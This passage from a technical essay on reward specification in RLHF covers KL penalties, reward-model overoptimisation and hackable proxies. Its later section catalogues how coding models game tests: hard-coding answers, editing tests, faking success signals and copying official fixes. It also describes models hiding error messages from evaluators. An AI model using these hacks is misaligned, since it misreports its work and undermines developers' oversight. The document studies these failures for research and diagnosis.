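The penalty makes the even split expressible, but a small β makes the split sensitive to errors in the reward. Suppose the reward for tails is too high by 0.01. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy answers tails 52.5% of the time. With β = 0.01, the correct difference in reward shrinks to about 0.0085, and the same error raises tails to 73%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference supports. A slight measurement error can then look like an inability to express variety.

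A network may also be unable to represent the optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rewards of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. When β is very small, the formula's optimal policy is close to the reference model with invalid outputs removed and the relative probabilities of valid outputs unchanged. The paper argues that the network may be unable to represent this policy. Training may then move towards a policy it can represent, which repeats a few valid outputs and so is almost always valid. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction and illustrates it with a toy model. If the prediction holds for large models, some of the loss of variety comes from the network and the optimiser, even though a suitable reward exists.

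The formula also assumes that the trainer computes the penalty exactly, but trainers estimate it from sampled responses and often cap extreme values to keep training stable. Tang, Chen and He (2026) show in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that capping changes the objective in a way that more data does not correct. Lambert reports that many recent recipes drop the penalty, which removes the guarantee that some reward makes the designers' target the unique optimum. Whether a reward could have encoded an objective can therefore depend on which recipe the developers used.

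### The same verdict for every user

Some requirements concern how a model's responses to different prompts relate to each other, and neither a complete record of the text nor a penalty helps with these. Suppose two users ask the model to assess the same argument, but one calls it convincing and the other calls it weak. The model can answer "sound" or "flawed", and the designers accept either as long as both users get the same answer.

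Tang and colleagues write the usual training objective as an average over prompts and over responses to each prompt, where each response contributes its reward minus its share of the KL penalty. Leave out the penalty for now and suppose that the two prompts are equally common. Write P_S and P_F for the rewards for answering "sound" and "flawed" to the user who praises the argument, and C_S and C_F for the rewards for the same answers to the user who criticises it. The four deterministic policies have these values:

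- Always "sound": (P_S + C_S)/2
- Always "flawed": (P_F + C_F)/2
- Agree with each user: (P_S + C_F)/2
- Contradict each user: (P_F + C_S)/2

As in Alice's task, the values of the two acceptable, consistent policies add up to the same total as the values of the two unacceptable ones. Any reward that makes both consistent policies optimal therefore also makes both unacceptable policies optimal, namely agreeing with every user and contradicting every user.

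This time, recording more text in the state doesn't help, because the two conversations are separate episodes and the second contains no record of the verdict the model gave in the first. The KL penalty doesn't help either, because it adds a separate term for each prompt. The two sums therefore remain equal, and the consistent policies can't both score higher than the inconsistent ones.

If the designers settle on a verdict, the expressivity gap disappears. If the argument is flawed, for example, a reward of 1 for "flawed" and 0 for "sound" on both prompts makes the consistent, correct policy the only optimal one. When a question has a correct answer, designers can therefore get consistency by rewarding correctness, and they have no reason to accept both verdicts. To attribute a model's flattery of its users to an expressivity gap, an investigator would have to find questions on which the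 designers had no preferred verdict and wanted only the same one on both prompts.

The designers could instead keep both verdicts acceptable and score the two prompts together. The trainer draws one response to each and gives a reward of 1 if the verdicts match and 0 otherwise. If the model answers "sound" with probability p to the first user and q to the second, the expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This equals 1 only when p and q are both 1 or both 0, so the two consistent policies are the only optimal ones. Multiplying p by q makes the value of an answer to one user depend on the answer to the other, which separate scores can't do. However, the paired reward encodes only consistency. A model that calls every argument sound gets the maximum reward, so the designers would also need to reward accuracy.

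The consistency demand also violates the independence axiom if each conversation counts as a separate outcome. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two consistent policies to use for both users. Each of the four combinations of prompt and verdict then occurs a quarter of the time, just as it would with a coin toss between the two inconsistent policies. Someone who assesses conversations one at a time has no basis for preferring the first coin toss, because the difference appears only when conversations are assessed in pairs. Subramani and colleagues ask whether objectives that violate such axioms are reasonable. This one is, but it can't be stated in terms of single conversations.

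Demands about repeated answers to one prompt have the same structure. For example, designers may want a model to suggest different story ideas when many people ask for one. A single suggestion can't be scored for variety, so the trainer has to score several together or rely on the penalty, as in the coin example. How much variety models lose in training is a separate, empirical question.

### Limits on how often something happens

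Designers may also limit the probability of some fault. Suppose a model can answer a medical question boldly or cautiously. A bold answer is more useful but sometimes breaches a policy on giving dosages, which a cautious answer never does. For simplicity, assume that every bold answer counts as a breach and that the designers allow breaches in at most 10% of responses.

Like the 50% threshold that Subramani and colleagues examined, this limit gives an ordering of policies that no score of individual responses can express. The designers are indifferent between a policy that never breaches and one that breaches 5% of the time, since both are within the limit. If a policy's value is its average score, these two policies have equal value only if bold and cautious answers score the same. But then a policy that always breaches also has that value, although the designers reject it. The same problem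 arises if the score depends on the full history, because the argument relies only on averaging.

A reward can often still make the designers' intended policy optimal. Suppose a bold answer is worth 1 and a cautious one 0, and the reward subtracts λ for each breach, so that a bold answer has a total reward of 1 − λ. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy is always bold if λ is below 1 and never bold if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, all policies tie. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each kind of answer half the time, a λ of about 1.22 makes the optimal policy bold in 10% of its responses, which is the most the limit allows. Developers don't need to calculate λ in advance, because they can raise it while the measured rate of breaches is above the limit and lower it while the rate is below.

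The objective still ranks the other policies wrongly. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the penalised objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from the optimal one, so choosing the optimum also fixes the ranking of every other policy. In the medical example, the divergence from the 10% optimum is about 0.105 for a policy with no breaches and 0.0005 for one that breaches 11% of the time. The objective therefore ranks the policy that breaks the limit above the one that fully respects it.

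Whether this matters depends on why the designers set the limit. If 10% was a rough figure, a model that stops at 11% does little harm. If the limit is legal, the designers can aim lower, say at 8%, and check the result. For a fault that should never happen, they can set the penalty much higher. With λ = 3, the optimal policy breaches about twice in a billion responses. No finite penalty brings the probability to zero, but at that level errors in detecting breaches would matter far more than the remaining probability.

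### The triviality objection

To calculate a reward by running the KL formula backwards, a designer needs the probability that the desired model gives to each possible response. Anyone who has those probabilities already has the desired model and doesn't need a reward to train it.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always optimal for some token-level reward. This holds for a model that flatters everyone and for one that never does, so the existence of a reward for a behaviour doesn't show that the reward resembles anything a designer would recognise as a goal.

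Such a reward also may not carry over to a different setting. In the coin example, the extra 0.085 for tails corrects the reference model's bias towards heads. If developers use the same reward with a reference that is already even, the optimal policy answers tails 70% of the time. Cao and colleagues show that many rewards produce the same optimal policy in one environment, so even a researcher who knows the policy perfectly can't tell which reward is the true one. To identify it up to a constant, the researcher needs the optimal policies for the same reward under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments.

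These are good reasons not to use the construction in practice, but the expressivity explanation still fails because it requires that no suitable reward exists. One example refutes that, even if the example would have been useless to the developers. These reasons concern whether anyone could have found or computed a suitable reward, which is a question about measurement.

Direct preference optimisation puts the backwards formula to practical use. It trains a model on comparisons between responses, without a separate reward model, and treats β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] as the reward, where π is the model being trained. Training raises this quantity for the response people preferred, relative to the one they rejected. The unknown constant cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Nobody has to know the desired probabilities beforehand, but all the information about what people want comes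 from the comparisons. If the people making them prefer flattery, the method will learn a reward for flattery.

A reward is useful when it is easier to specify than the behaviour it encodes. A program that checks whether a list is sorted takes a few lines, and its author doesn't need to know how to write a sorting function. Nobody has a check that short for honest advice or a well-judged essay, so language model developers use ratings, rubrics and judges, each of which can differ from the reward they needed.

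## Testing whether the reward mismeasured the objective

Once an investigator has found that some reward encodes the objective, they still need to determine whether anyone could have computed that reward during training, where the proxy departed from it, and whether that departure produced the failure. Proofs can't settle these questions, because the answers depend on what the evaluators saw, how they labelled it and how training used the labels.

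### Facts that the evaluator cannot see

The investigator can start by listing the facts on which a suitable reward depends, then ask which person or instrument could have observed each one before the policy was updated. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when the evaluator misses some of these facts. In its main example, a language model installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on a graphics card. The evaluator sees only a log. The driver installs correctly, which earns 1 point, but CUDA fails, which loses 5. If the error appears in the log, the evaluator values the run at −4. But the model can discard error messages by adding a few characters to its command. The log then shows only the driver installation, and the evaluator values the run at +1.

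Whether training teaches the model to hide errors depends on how the evaluator interprets a log that doesn't mention CUDA. The model may have hidden a failed installation, or it may never have tried to install CUDA. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, hiding errors is the best policy under the learned reward. A more suspicious evaluator values such logs so little that hiding errors is no longer the best policy. Lang and colleagues calculated the level of suspicion at which the best policy changes, and the learned policy changed at that level in their simulated training runs.

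Lang and colleagues also prove a general result about rewards learned from such feedback, which measure how good a run looks to the evaluator. On average, how good a policy looks equals its true value, plus the amount by which the evaluator overestimates its runs, minus the amount by which the evaluator underestimates them. So if training finds a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is worth less, the evaluator must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the best policy. They call the first case deceptive inflation, which includes hiding errors, and the second overjustification. In their example of overjustification, the model fills the log with detail that the evaluator would rather not read, to prove that an installation worked. The result assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

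Developers who know what the evaluator can't see can sometimes correct for it, but the comparisons may not contain enough information. Some ambiguity is harmless. For example, comparisons show only the differences between rewards, which leaves an added constant unknown, but that constant doesn't affect which policy is best (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Hidden facts create a more harmful ambiguity. Suppose a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether the model's command would show error messages or discard them, and the evaluator considers the two equally likely. The evaluator's comparisons then reveal only the average value of the two commands, say 5. A reward of 5 for each fits the data, but so does a reward of 0 for the command that shows errors and 10 for the one that discards them. The second reward encourages the model to discard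 errors, and further comparisons between logs cannot rule it out. Lang and colleagues prove that two reward functions fit the same feedback if and only if their totals differ by a constant plus a part that, for every possible log, averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs.

In four simulated cases, Lang and colleagues told the learning algorithm exactly what the evaluator believed after seeing each log. The algorithm found the truly best policy in three of them, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. In one of the three successes, the data still left the reward ambiguous, and they attributed that success to luck. Developers working with real evaluators would also have to estimate those beliefs.

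Failures involving hidden facts can have different diagnoses. For the CUDA installation, a script could have inspected the computer after each run, so the failure is proxy measurement error. An investigator who considers only rewards computed from the log would call it an expressivity gap, just as a reward computed from a single camera image can't encode a grasp. In other cases, no instrument could measure the hidden fact in time. Suppose designers want career advice that the user will still be glad of in ten years. A reward given after ten years would encode this, but no developer can wait that long to update a model.

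This last case is an unmeasurable objective, and it supports neither side of the dispute. There is no expressivity gap, because a suitable reward exists and has an ordinary form, and nobody made an error that better criteria, labels or coverage would have corrected. Developers need a new source of information, such as an early sign that reliably predicts how the advice will turn out. The verdict can change, since an objective that nobody can measure now may become measurable with the right instrument.

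### Five places where a proxy goes wrong

If someone could have computed a suitable reward, the investigator next looks for where the proxy departed from it. The error can occur in five places, and a different experiment detects it in each.

A failure caused by a wrong criterion persists even when the criterion is measured perfectly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments where they also knew the true reward. In one, a policy controlled a car that was joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of traffic. Small networks let the car merge. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road, so the more numerous cars already on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average journey time, because the stopped car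 never arrived. The simulator measured speed exactly, so noise can't explain the failure. An investigator can test for a wrong criterion by asking the designers to rank the failing and the wanted behaviour without mentioning the criterion, then checking whether applying the criterion correctly gives the same ranking.

**Mistaken labels.** Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and variable between people. In one comparison they print, two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, but added that political positions can change and advised checking a recent source. The labeller preferred the second answer. A hurried labeller might have chosen the first, and anyone who looked up the answer would have reversed that label. To check for such mistakes, an investigator can ask better-informed people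 to relabel a random sample without a time limit. If many of their corrections go in the same direction, the original labels were biased, not just noisy.

When relevant facts are hidden from labellers, giving them more information changes their labels but giving them more time doesn't. An investigator can separate these effects by giving one group more time with the original material and another group the complete record, such as the state of the computer after an installation.

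A reward model can generalise poorly even from correct labels. In the comparison about South Africa, the label rightly favours the correct answer, but that answer is also longer and more cautious than the other. If these features usually occur together in the training data, a reward model can predict the labels well by scoring length. It will then agree with careful labellers about responses from the original model but disagree with them about responses from the trained policy. The investigator can test for this by collecting labels on the trained policy's responses, or by writing pairs of answers that differ in only one feature.

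A reward can mismeasure the objective by checking too few cases. The five tests that the median function passed with stored answers were each correct, but they covered too few inputs. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors congestion only on its highways and so pushes traffic onto local streets. Behavior that exploits such a gap passes every check used in training but fails new checks of the same type. To detect it, an investigator needs tests, prompts or locations that the developers kept out of training.

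### Training against a known reference

All these experiments need a judgement better than the proxy's, and careful human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced people with a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between three million and three billion parameters on these labels and optimised language models against the proxies.

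They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured how far each method had moved the policy with d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the starting model's average gold score set to zero, the gold score R followed these curves:

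- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score rises until d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses, and falls back to its starting level at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

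The shape of the curve is a clue to the kind of error. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward. Half of any gain in the proxy is then a gain in the true reward, however strong the optimisation. Such noise makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy, but can't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to poor generalisation, for example when a reward model has learned that longer answers are better and the policy makes them longer than any in the training data. The labels in their experiment were correct by definition, so mistaken labellers can't have contributed. Larger proxy models and more comparisons both reduced the fall.

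Researchers have since found similar patterns with other methods and newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimisation and related methods. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human ones.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and increased M from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL divergence K. The square root of log M fitted their results closely, although log M itself fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.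 The pattern persisted when they added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. They selected or reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy, so the exact formula may not hold for reinforcement learning.

The formula implies that more comparisons of the same kind help only a little. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%, and doubling it again adds less than 3%. So a developer who doubles the number of labels and sees hardly any improvement has learned little about whether the reward has the right form.

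None of these testbeds could have revealed an expressivity gap. The gold model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, as the proxy does, so a suitable reward of the required form exists by construction. If the people it replaced wanted something that no such number encodes, the researchers discarded that part of the objective by replacing them. These experiments show that measurement error alone can produce overoptimisation, but not how often real objectives also have an expressivity gap. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

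### Almost every imperfect proxy is exploitable

An investigator learns little from finding that a policy could have exploited the proxy, because nearly every proxy can be exploited. Joar Skalse and three co-authors proved this in 2022. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. As Aouad and colleagues summarise the result, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, except in trivial cases.

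An example with one prompt and three possible responses shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose the true rewards for responses A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 3, 1 and 0, so the proxy ranks the responses correctly. A policy that always gives B has a true value and a proxy value of 1. A policy that gives A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time has a higher proxy value, 1.2, but a lower true value, 0.8. The proxy is therefore hackable, although it does no harm if training continues until the policy always gives A.

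The same reasoning applies to larger problems. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are how often it takes each action. Unless the proxy and the true reward agree about every change in these weights, some change raises one and lowers the other. The theorem therefore shows that some policy could exploit the proxy, but it doesn't show that training will find one. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, five of the nine flawed rewards lowered the true reward, and in four of those five it fell abruptly as the policy became more capable. One of the harmless proxies, in an aeroplane game, rewarded the policy for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less but flew further and passed more checkpoints, which raised the true score. The proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most of the nine cases, so a high correlation doesn't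 guarantee that a proxy is safe.

Even a reward model with low training error can lead to a policy with high regret, meaning one whose true value is far below the best available, as Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the starting model's responses contains an invented quotation. The reward model correctly scores every other response 0, but it gives those with invented quotations 10 instead of −1. Its average error is then only 0.0011, and a test set of 1,000 responses from the same starting model has a 90% chance of containing no invented quotations. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of these responses, relative to the others, by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so 69% of its responses contain invented quotations. The error therefore has to be lower when overrated responses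 are rarer in the data.

More data from the same source may not make a reward model accurate on the trained policy's responses. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out that a reward model usually can't match people's preferences everywhere, so it fits best where it has the most data. Even with unlimited comparisons, the best fit to the starting model's responses generally isn't the best fit to the trained policy's. In a two-dimensional example, their reward model was accurate near the starting policy but became less accurate as the policy moved away, and the true reward rose and then fell. An investigator should therefore measure a reward model's accuracy on the responses that training actually produced.

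### Ruling out the optimiser and the policy's generalisation

To test whether the proxy reward was higher for the failure than for the wanted behaviour, the investigator should score responses of both kinds exactly as in training, including any KL penalty. The comparison should cover many prompts, because a single pair of responses can be unrepresentative.

If the wanted responses score higher, the developers can test whether the optimiser failed to find them. They train the model to imitate those responses and then restart reinforcement learning with the same reward. If the policy keeps the wanted behaviour, the original run probably never reached it. If the policy drifts back to the failure, the reward or something else in the training objective is causing it.

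Another check is to optimise the same reward with a second method, such as best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling doesn't update the policy, so if it selects the same bad responses as reinforcement learning, the updates are unlikely to be the cause. If only reinforcement learning produces the failure, the optimiser is the more likely cause, though best-of-n sampling may not have searched far enough from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement. Yet the two methods gave similar curves of gold score against proxy score, and the gold score fell behind the proxy in both.

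To test whether the policy generalised badly, the investigator can use the proxy reward to score the failures seen in deployment. If these scores are low, and good behaviour scored high in training, the proxy reward was correct in both cases and the policy generalised badly from it. Further training on the deployment prompts with the same reward should then remove the failures. If the failures score high, this training will make them more common.

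Finally, the developers can check whether the failure predates reinforcement learning by measuring how often it occurs beforehand and at several points during training. A rate that starts at 30% and stays there suggests that the failure was already present and that reinforcement learning did not remove it. If the proxy scored the failure and the wanted behaviour equally, measurement error explains why the failure persisted but not how it began.

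### What a repair can establish

The most direct way to test the measurement explanation is to correct the suspected error in the reward, train again from the same starting model and compare how often the failure occurs. Developers must keep the reward's mathematical form, the prompts, the optimiser, the amount of training and the KL penalty unchanged. Otherwise, they can't tell which change produced any improvement.

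Ackermann and colleagues' work shows how easily a repair can be confounded. To correct a reward model that had become inaccurate as the policy changed, they retrained it on the original comparisons, without new labels, and gave more weight to pairs that the current policy was more likely to write. A one-billion-parameter model trained to summarise posts, with a gold model as the judge, beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% after their full procedure, averaged over three runs.

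The full procedure also changed the KL penalty to measure divergence from a recent version of the policy instead of the original. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time, the new penalty with the old reward model won 67.5%, and the full procedure won 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the new penalty, with the reward model unchanged. The remaining 4.2 points are weak evidence, since results varied by two or three points between runs in the main experiment. The reweighting was also very mild, because Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001. A pair that had become a thousand times as likely counted less than 1% more than before. Their procedure may well be useful, but the experiment doesn't show that an inaccurate reward model caused most of the original shortfall.

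The KL penalty can also mislead in the other direction. A stronger penalty may make a failure rarer only because the policy has moved less from its starting point, even if the reward is unchanged. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

Suppose a clean repair reduces a failure from 40% of responses to 10%. A reward of the same form removed 30 percentage points of the failure, so that part was measurement error. The investigator has to count failures with a method not used in the repair, such as new human labels, because the policy may have learned to exploit the corrected proxy in a different way. The remaining 10% could come from another measurement error, the optimiser, an inherited habit or an expressivity gap.

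A failed repair is much harder to interpret. The developers may have corrected the wrong error, or corrected the right one too weakly, for example by doubling a set of labels that was already large. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a correction for answer length did not relieve overoptimisation and may have made it worse. One would also expect this result if length was only one of several features that the method had learned to overvalue, so it doesn't suggest that no reward could have encoded good answers.

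Establishing an expressivity gap takes a proof that the designers' demands conflict, like the proof for the two users who should get the same verdict. Failed repairs aren't enough, however many there are, because the next one might succeed. A matching experiment would change the reward's form but keep the information the same. For the two users, the same judge would read the same text twice, scoring the verdicts separately the first time and together the second. If scoring them together removes an inconsistency that separate scores provably can't rule out without forbidding an acceptable verdict, the form of the reward was at fault.

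## Coding models that special-case tests

Cheating is easier to diagnose in coding than flattery or padding, because developers can run a suspect program again with new inputs and untouched tests. Models that pass tests without solving the task do so in a few recurring ways:

- Hard-coded outputs: the program recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers.
- Altered tests: the model edits or deletes the test files, or changes the software that runs them.
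- False signals of success: the program stops the test run early with the exit code that means "no errors", or returns an object that counts as equal to anything.
- Recovered solutions: the model finds the official fix in the project's history, elsewhere on the computer or on the internet, and copies it.

*LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports how common some of these were before its developers added defences. Agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases, read the project's history in 4.6% to 20.5%, and downloaded the official fix in 1.9%. In 2.5% of cases the grading program itself applied the official fix, so the agent earned the reward regardless of what it wrote.

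Models also cheat after training is finished. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that models had found leaked solutions and copied the grader's answers. In one case, OpenAI's o3 replaced the computer's time function to mislead the scoring program.

### A lookup table that squares three numbers

Suppose the task is to write a function that squares any whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the trainer tests it on 2, 5 and 9. A program that returns x × x gets full marks, but so does one that stores the answers 4, 25 and 81 for the tested inputs and returns 0 for everything else.

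Now the trainer adds held-out inputs, drawing each at random from the full range after the model has submitted its program. The lookup table gets a held-out input right only if it happens to be 2, 5 or 9, which has a probability of 0.003. Its average reward depends on how the trainer combines the tests:

| Held-out inputs | Reward of 1 only if every test passes | Reward equal to the share of tests passed |
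|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.00000003 | 0.50 |
| 97 | practically 0 | 0.03 |

The program that multiplies earns 1 in every row. The trainer has corrected what the reward measures, but the reward is still a single number computed from the submitted program.

A model could respond by storing more answers, but a table with 500 entries still fails on half of the held-out inputs. Only a table with all 1,000 entries passes every time, and that table is correct on every permitted input. Designers who still object to it must want something else, such as short code or a function that also works for larger numbers, and they have to state that requirement.

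Random tests are much worse at finding rare mistakes. If a function has 1,000 possible inputs and is wrong only for the input 437, it passes 100 random tests about 90% of the time. With so small a range, the trainer could test every input.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large tasks, from building a program that reads a data format to building an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined those features. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table instead of compiling anything.

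Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which probably overstates the cheating. Combining features is harder than writing them separately, so many of the failures could be ordinary mistakes, which would also fit with weaker models having larger gaps.

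*Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a solution as a hack only if the code copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them. The stricter definition matters more for judging the model than for judging the reward, because a test suite that gives full marks to a broken program has mismeasured it whether the model cheated or made a mistake.

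### A reward that exists but is not always computable

We can state the designers' objective without referring to a reward: the program must be correct on every permitted input, and the tests must be left untouched. Each attempt either meets this standard or doesn't, so designers can encode it by giving the whole attempt a reward of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The conflict in Alice's task doesn't arise here, because designers can accept two different correct programs without having to accept a wrong one.

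Whether anyone can compute this reward is a harder question. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, cites Rice's theorem. The theorem states that if a property concerns only what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

The squaring task shows why, if we allow every whole number as an input. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a function squares every whole number correctly. For any program P, we can write a function that runs P, ignores its output, and then returns x × x. This function is correct exactly when P eventually stops. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether every program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

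So in general, program correctness is an objective that can't be measured. In practice, trainers can avoid the theorem by setting a time limit and a finite range of inputs, since a program that runs too long then fails. Testing every input may still take too long. At a billion tests per second, testing a function of one 64-bit number would take about 585 years.

Undecidability does little to explain the documented hacks. A single wrong output proves that a program is wrong, and a lookup table of test answers gives a wrong output on nearly any new input. The trainer can catch an edited test file just by comparing it with the original. Trainers still can't check programs that have very rare errors or whose correctness depends on a question nobody can settle.

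Trainers can also reward only programs that come with a proof of correctness. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a formal verifier, a program that checks whether code meets a mathematical specification for all inputs. After training, models produced verified programs for 93.5% of held-out coding tasks on one benchmark, up from 66.1%, and for 100% on another, up from 56.3%. Such a verifier rejects correct programs that lack a proof, but this is often an acceptable tradeoff for not rewarding wrong ones.

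Even this reward can go wrong. Ma and colleagues warn that a model can make the verifier assume what the proof was supposed to establish. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), some prompts included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model learned to return the helper's output instead of writing the algorithm. The verifier correctly confirmed that the output met the specification, but the specification didn't require the new algorithm the designers wanted, so the criterion was wrong. The designers could have removed the helper or forbidden calls to it.

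### Tests that accept wrong programs and reject correct ones

Test suites used in practice accept some wrong solutions and reject some correct ones. Rajan (2026) audited two public collections of coding tasks and found that the tests for between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

OpenAI found the opposite error in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. It audited 138 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and reported in *Why We No Longer Evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Because of that selection, the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other problem is sound, about 16% of the 500 are flawed.

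The Qwen Team describes how such errors arise. Developers turn a past change to a software project into a task by using the problem description as the instruction and the project's own tests as the verifier. The instruction may leave out details that the people who made the change agreed on in private. Some tests check features that the instruction never mentions, and some require a spelling mistake from the original code. When the team removed tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, the trained model improved on two of three benchmarks and stayed about the same on the third.

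Rejecting correct programs can do more harm in training than accepting wrong ones. In the squaring example, the correct program and the lookup table earned the same reward. Suppose instead that one test wrongly expects 26 as the square of 5. Now x × x earns 0 and a table that stores 26 earns 1, so a model can earn the proxy reward only by following the test instead of the instruction.

### Cheating against instructions

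In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately created this conflict between tests and specification to measure how often models cheat. They took existing coding tasks and either changed the expected answer in one test or added a test that contradicted another, so a model could pass only by violating the specification. They told the models to follow the written specification and not to modify the tests.

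OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction. Others recognised the test inputs, made their outputs count as equal to anything, or counted calls to a function so they could return different outputs for the same input.

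The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated. On short problems with contradictory tests, changing the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The loosest prompt made the impossible request that models both follow the specification and pass all the tests. That ambiguity does not fully explain the cheating, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the request to pass all the tests was removed. The strictest prompt told models to stop and report a flawed test, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time.

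Zhong and colleagues also let models flag a task for human attention and stop. This cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory software tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

These changes happened without further training, so they show that a model can often behave as the designers want if the request is clear and includes an acceptable alternative to passing. They don't show what its training rewarded. Similarly, if a model cheats despite a clear prohibition, that doesn't show that the prohibition can't be encoded in a reward. If a trainer rewards every pass, even when the prompt forbids cheating, the model has no incentive to obey. Subtracting a point for a forbidden edit would create that incentive.

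When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, because a model can't guess a contradictory requirement that it has never seen. Hiding the tests removes the opportunity to cheat, so the result provides little evidence about whether the model would still try.

### How much the training reward contributed

As with the robotic hand, a model can learn to cheat even if honest solutions earn just as much reward. Suppose that on a hard problem, each response has a 1% chance of being an honest solution and a 5% chance of being a working hack. Among eight responses, there is an 8% chance of at least one honest solution and a 34% chance of at least one hack. If both earn a reward of 1, the model will probably learn to hack first.

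In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with exploitable rewards. They showed that this training can draw out cheating methods a model already knows from other sources, and that a model that learns to cheat on tests can become misaligned more broadly.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, applied the same design to four openly available models. They trained each for 500 steps on hard programming problems, using an evaluator that the submitted code could interfere with. A stricter evaluator ran the same test inputs in isolation, but its results never affected the reward. They counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contained a known cheating method, passed the first evaluator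 and failed the stricter one.

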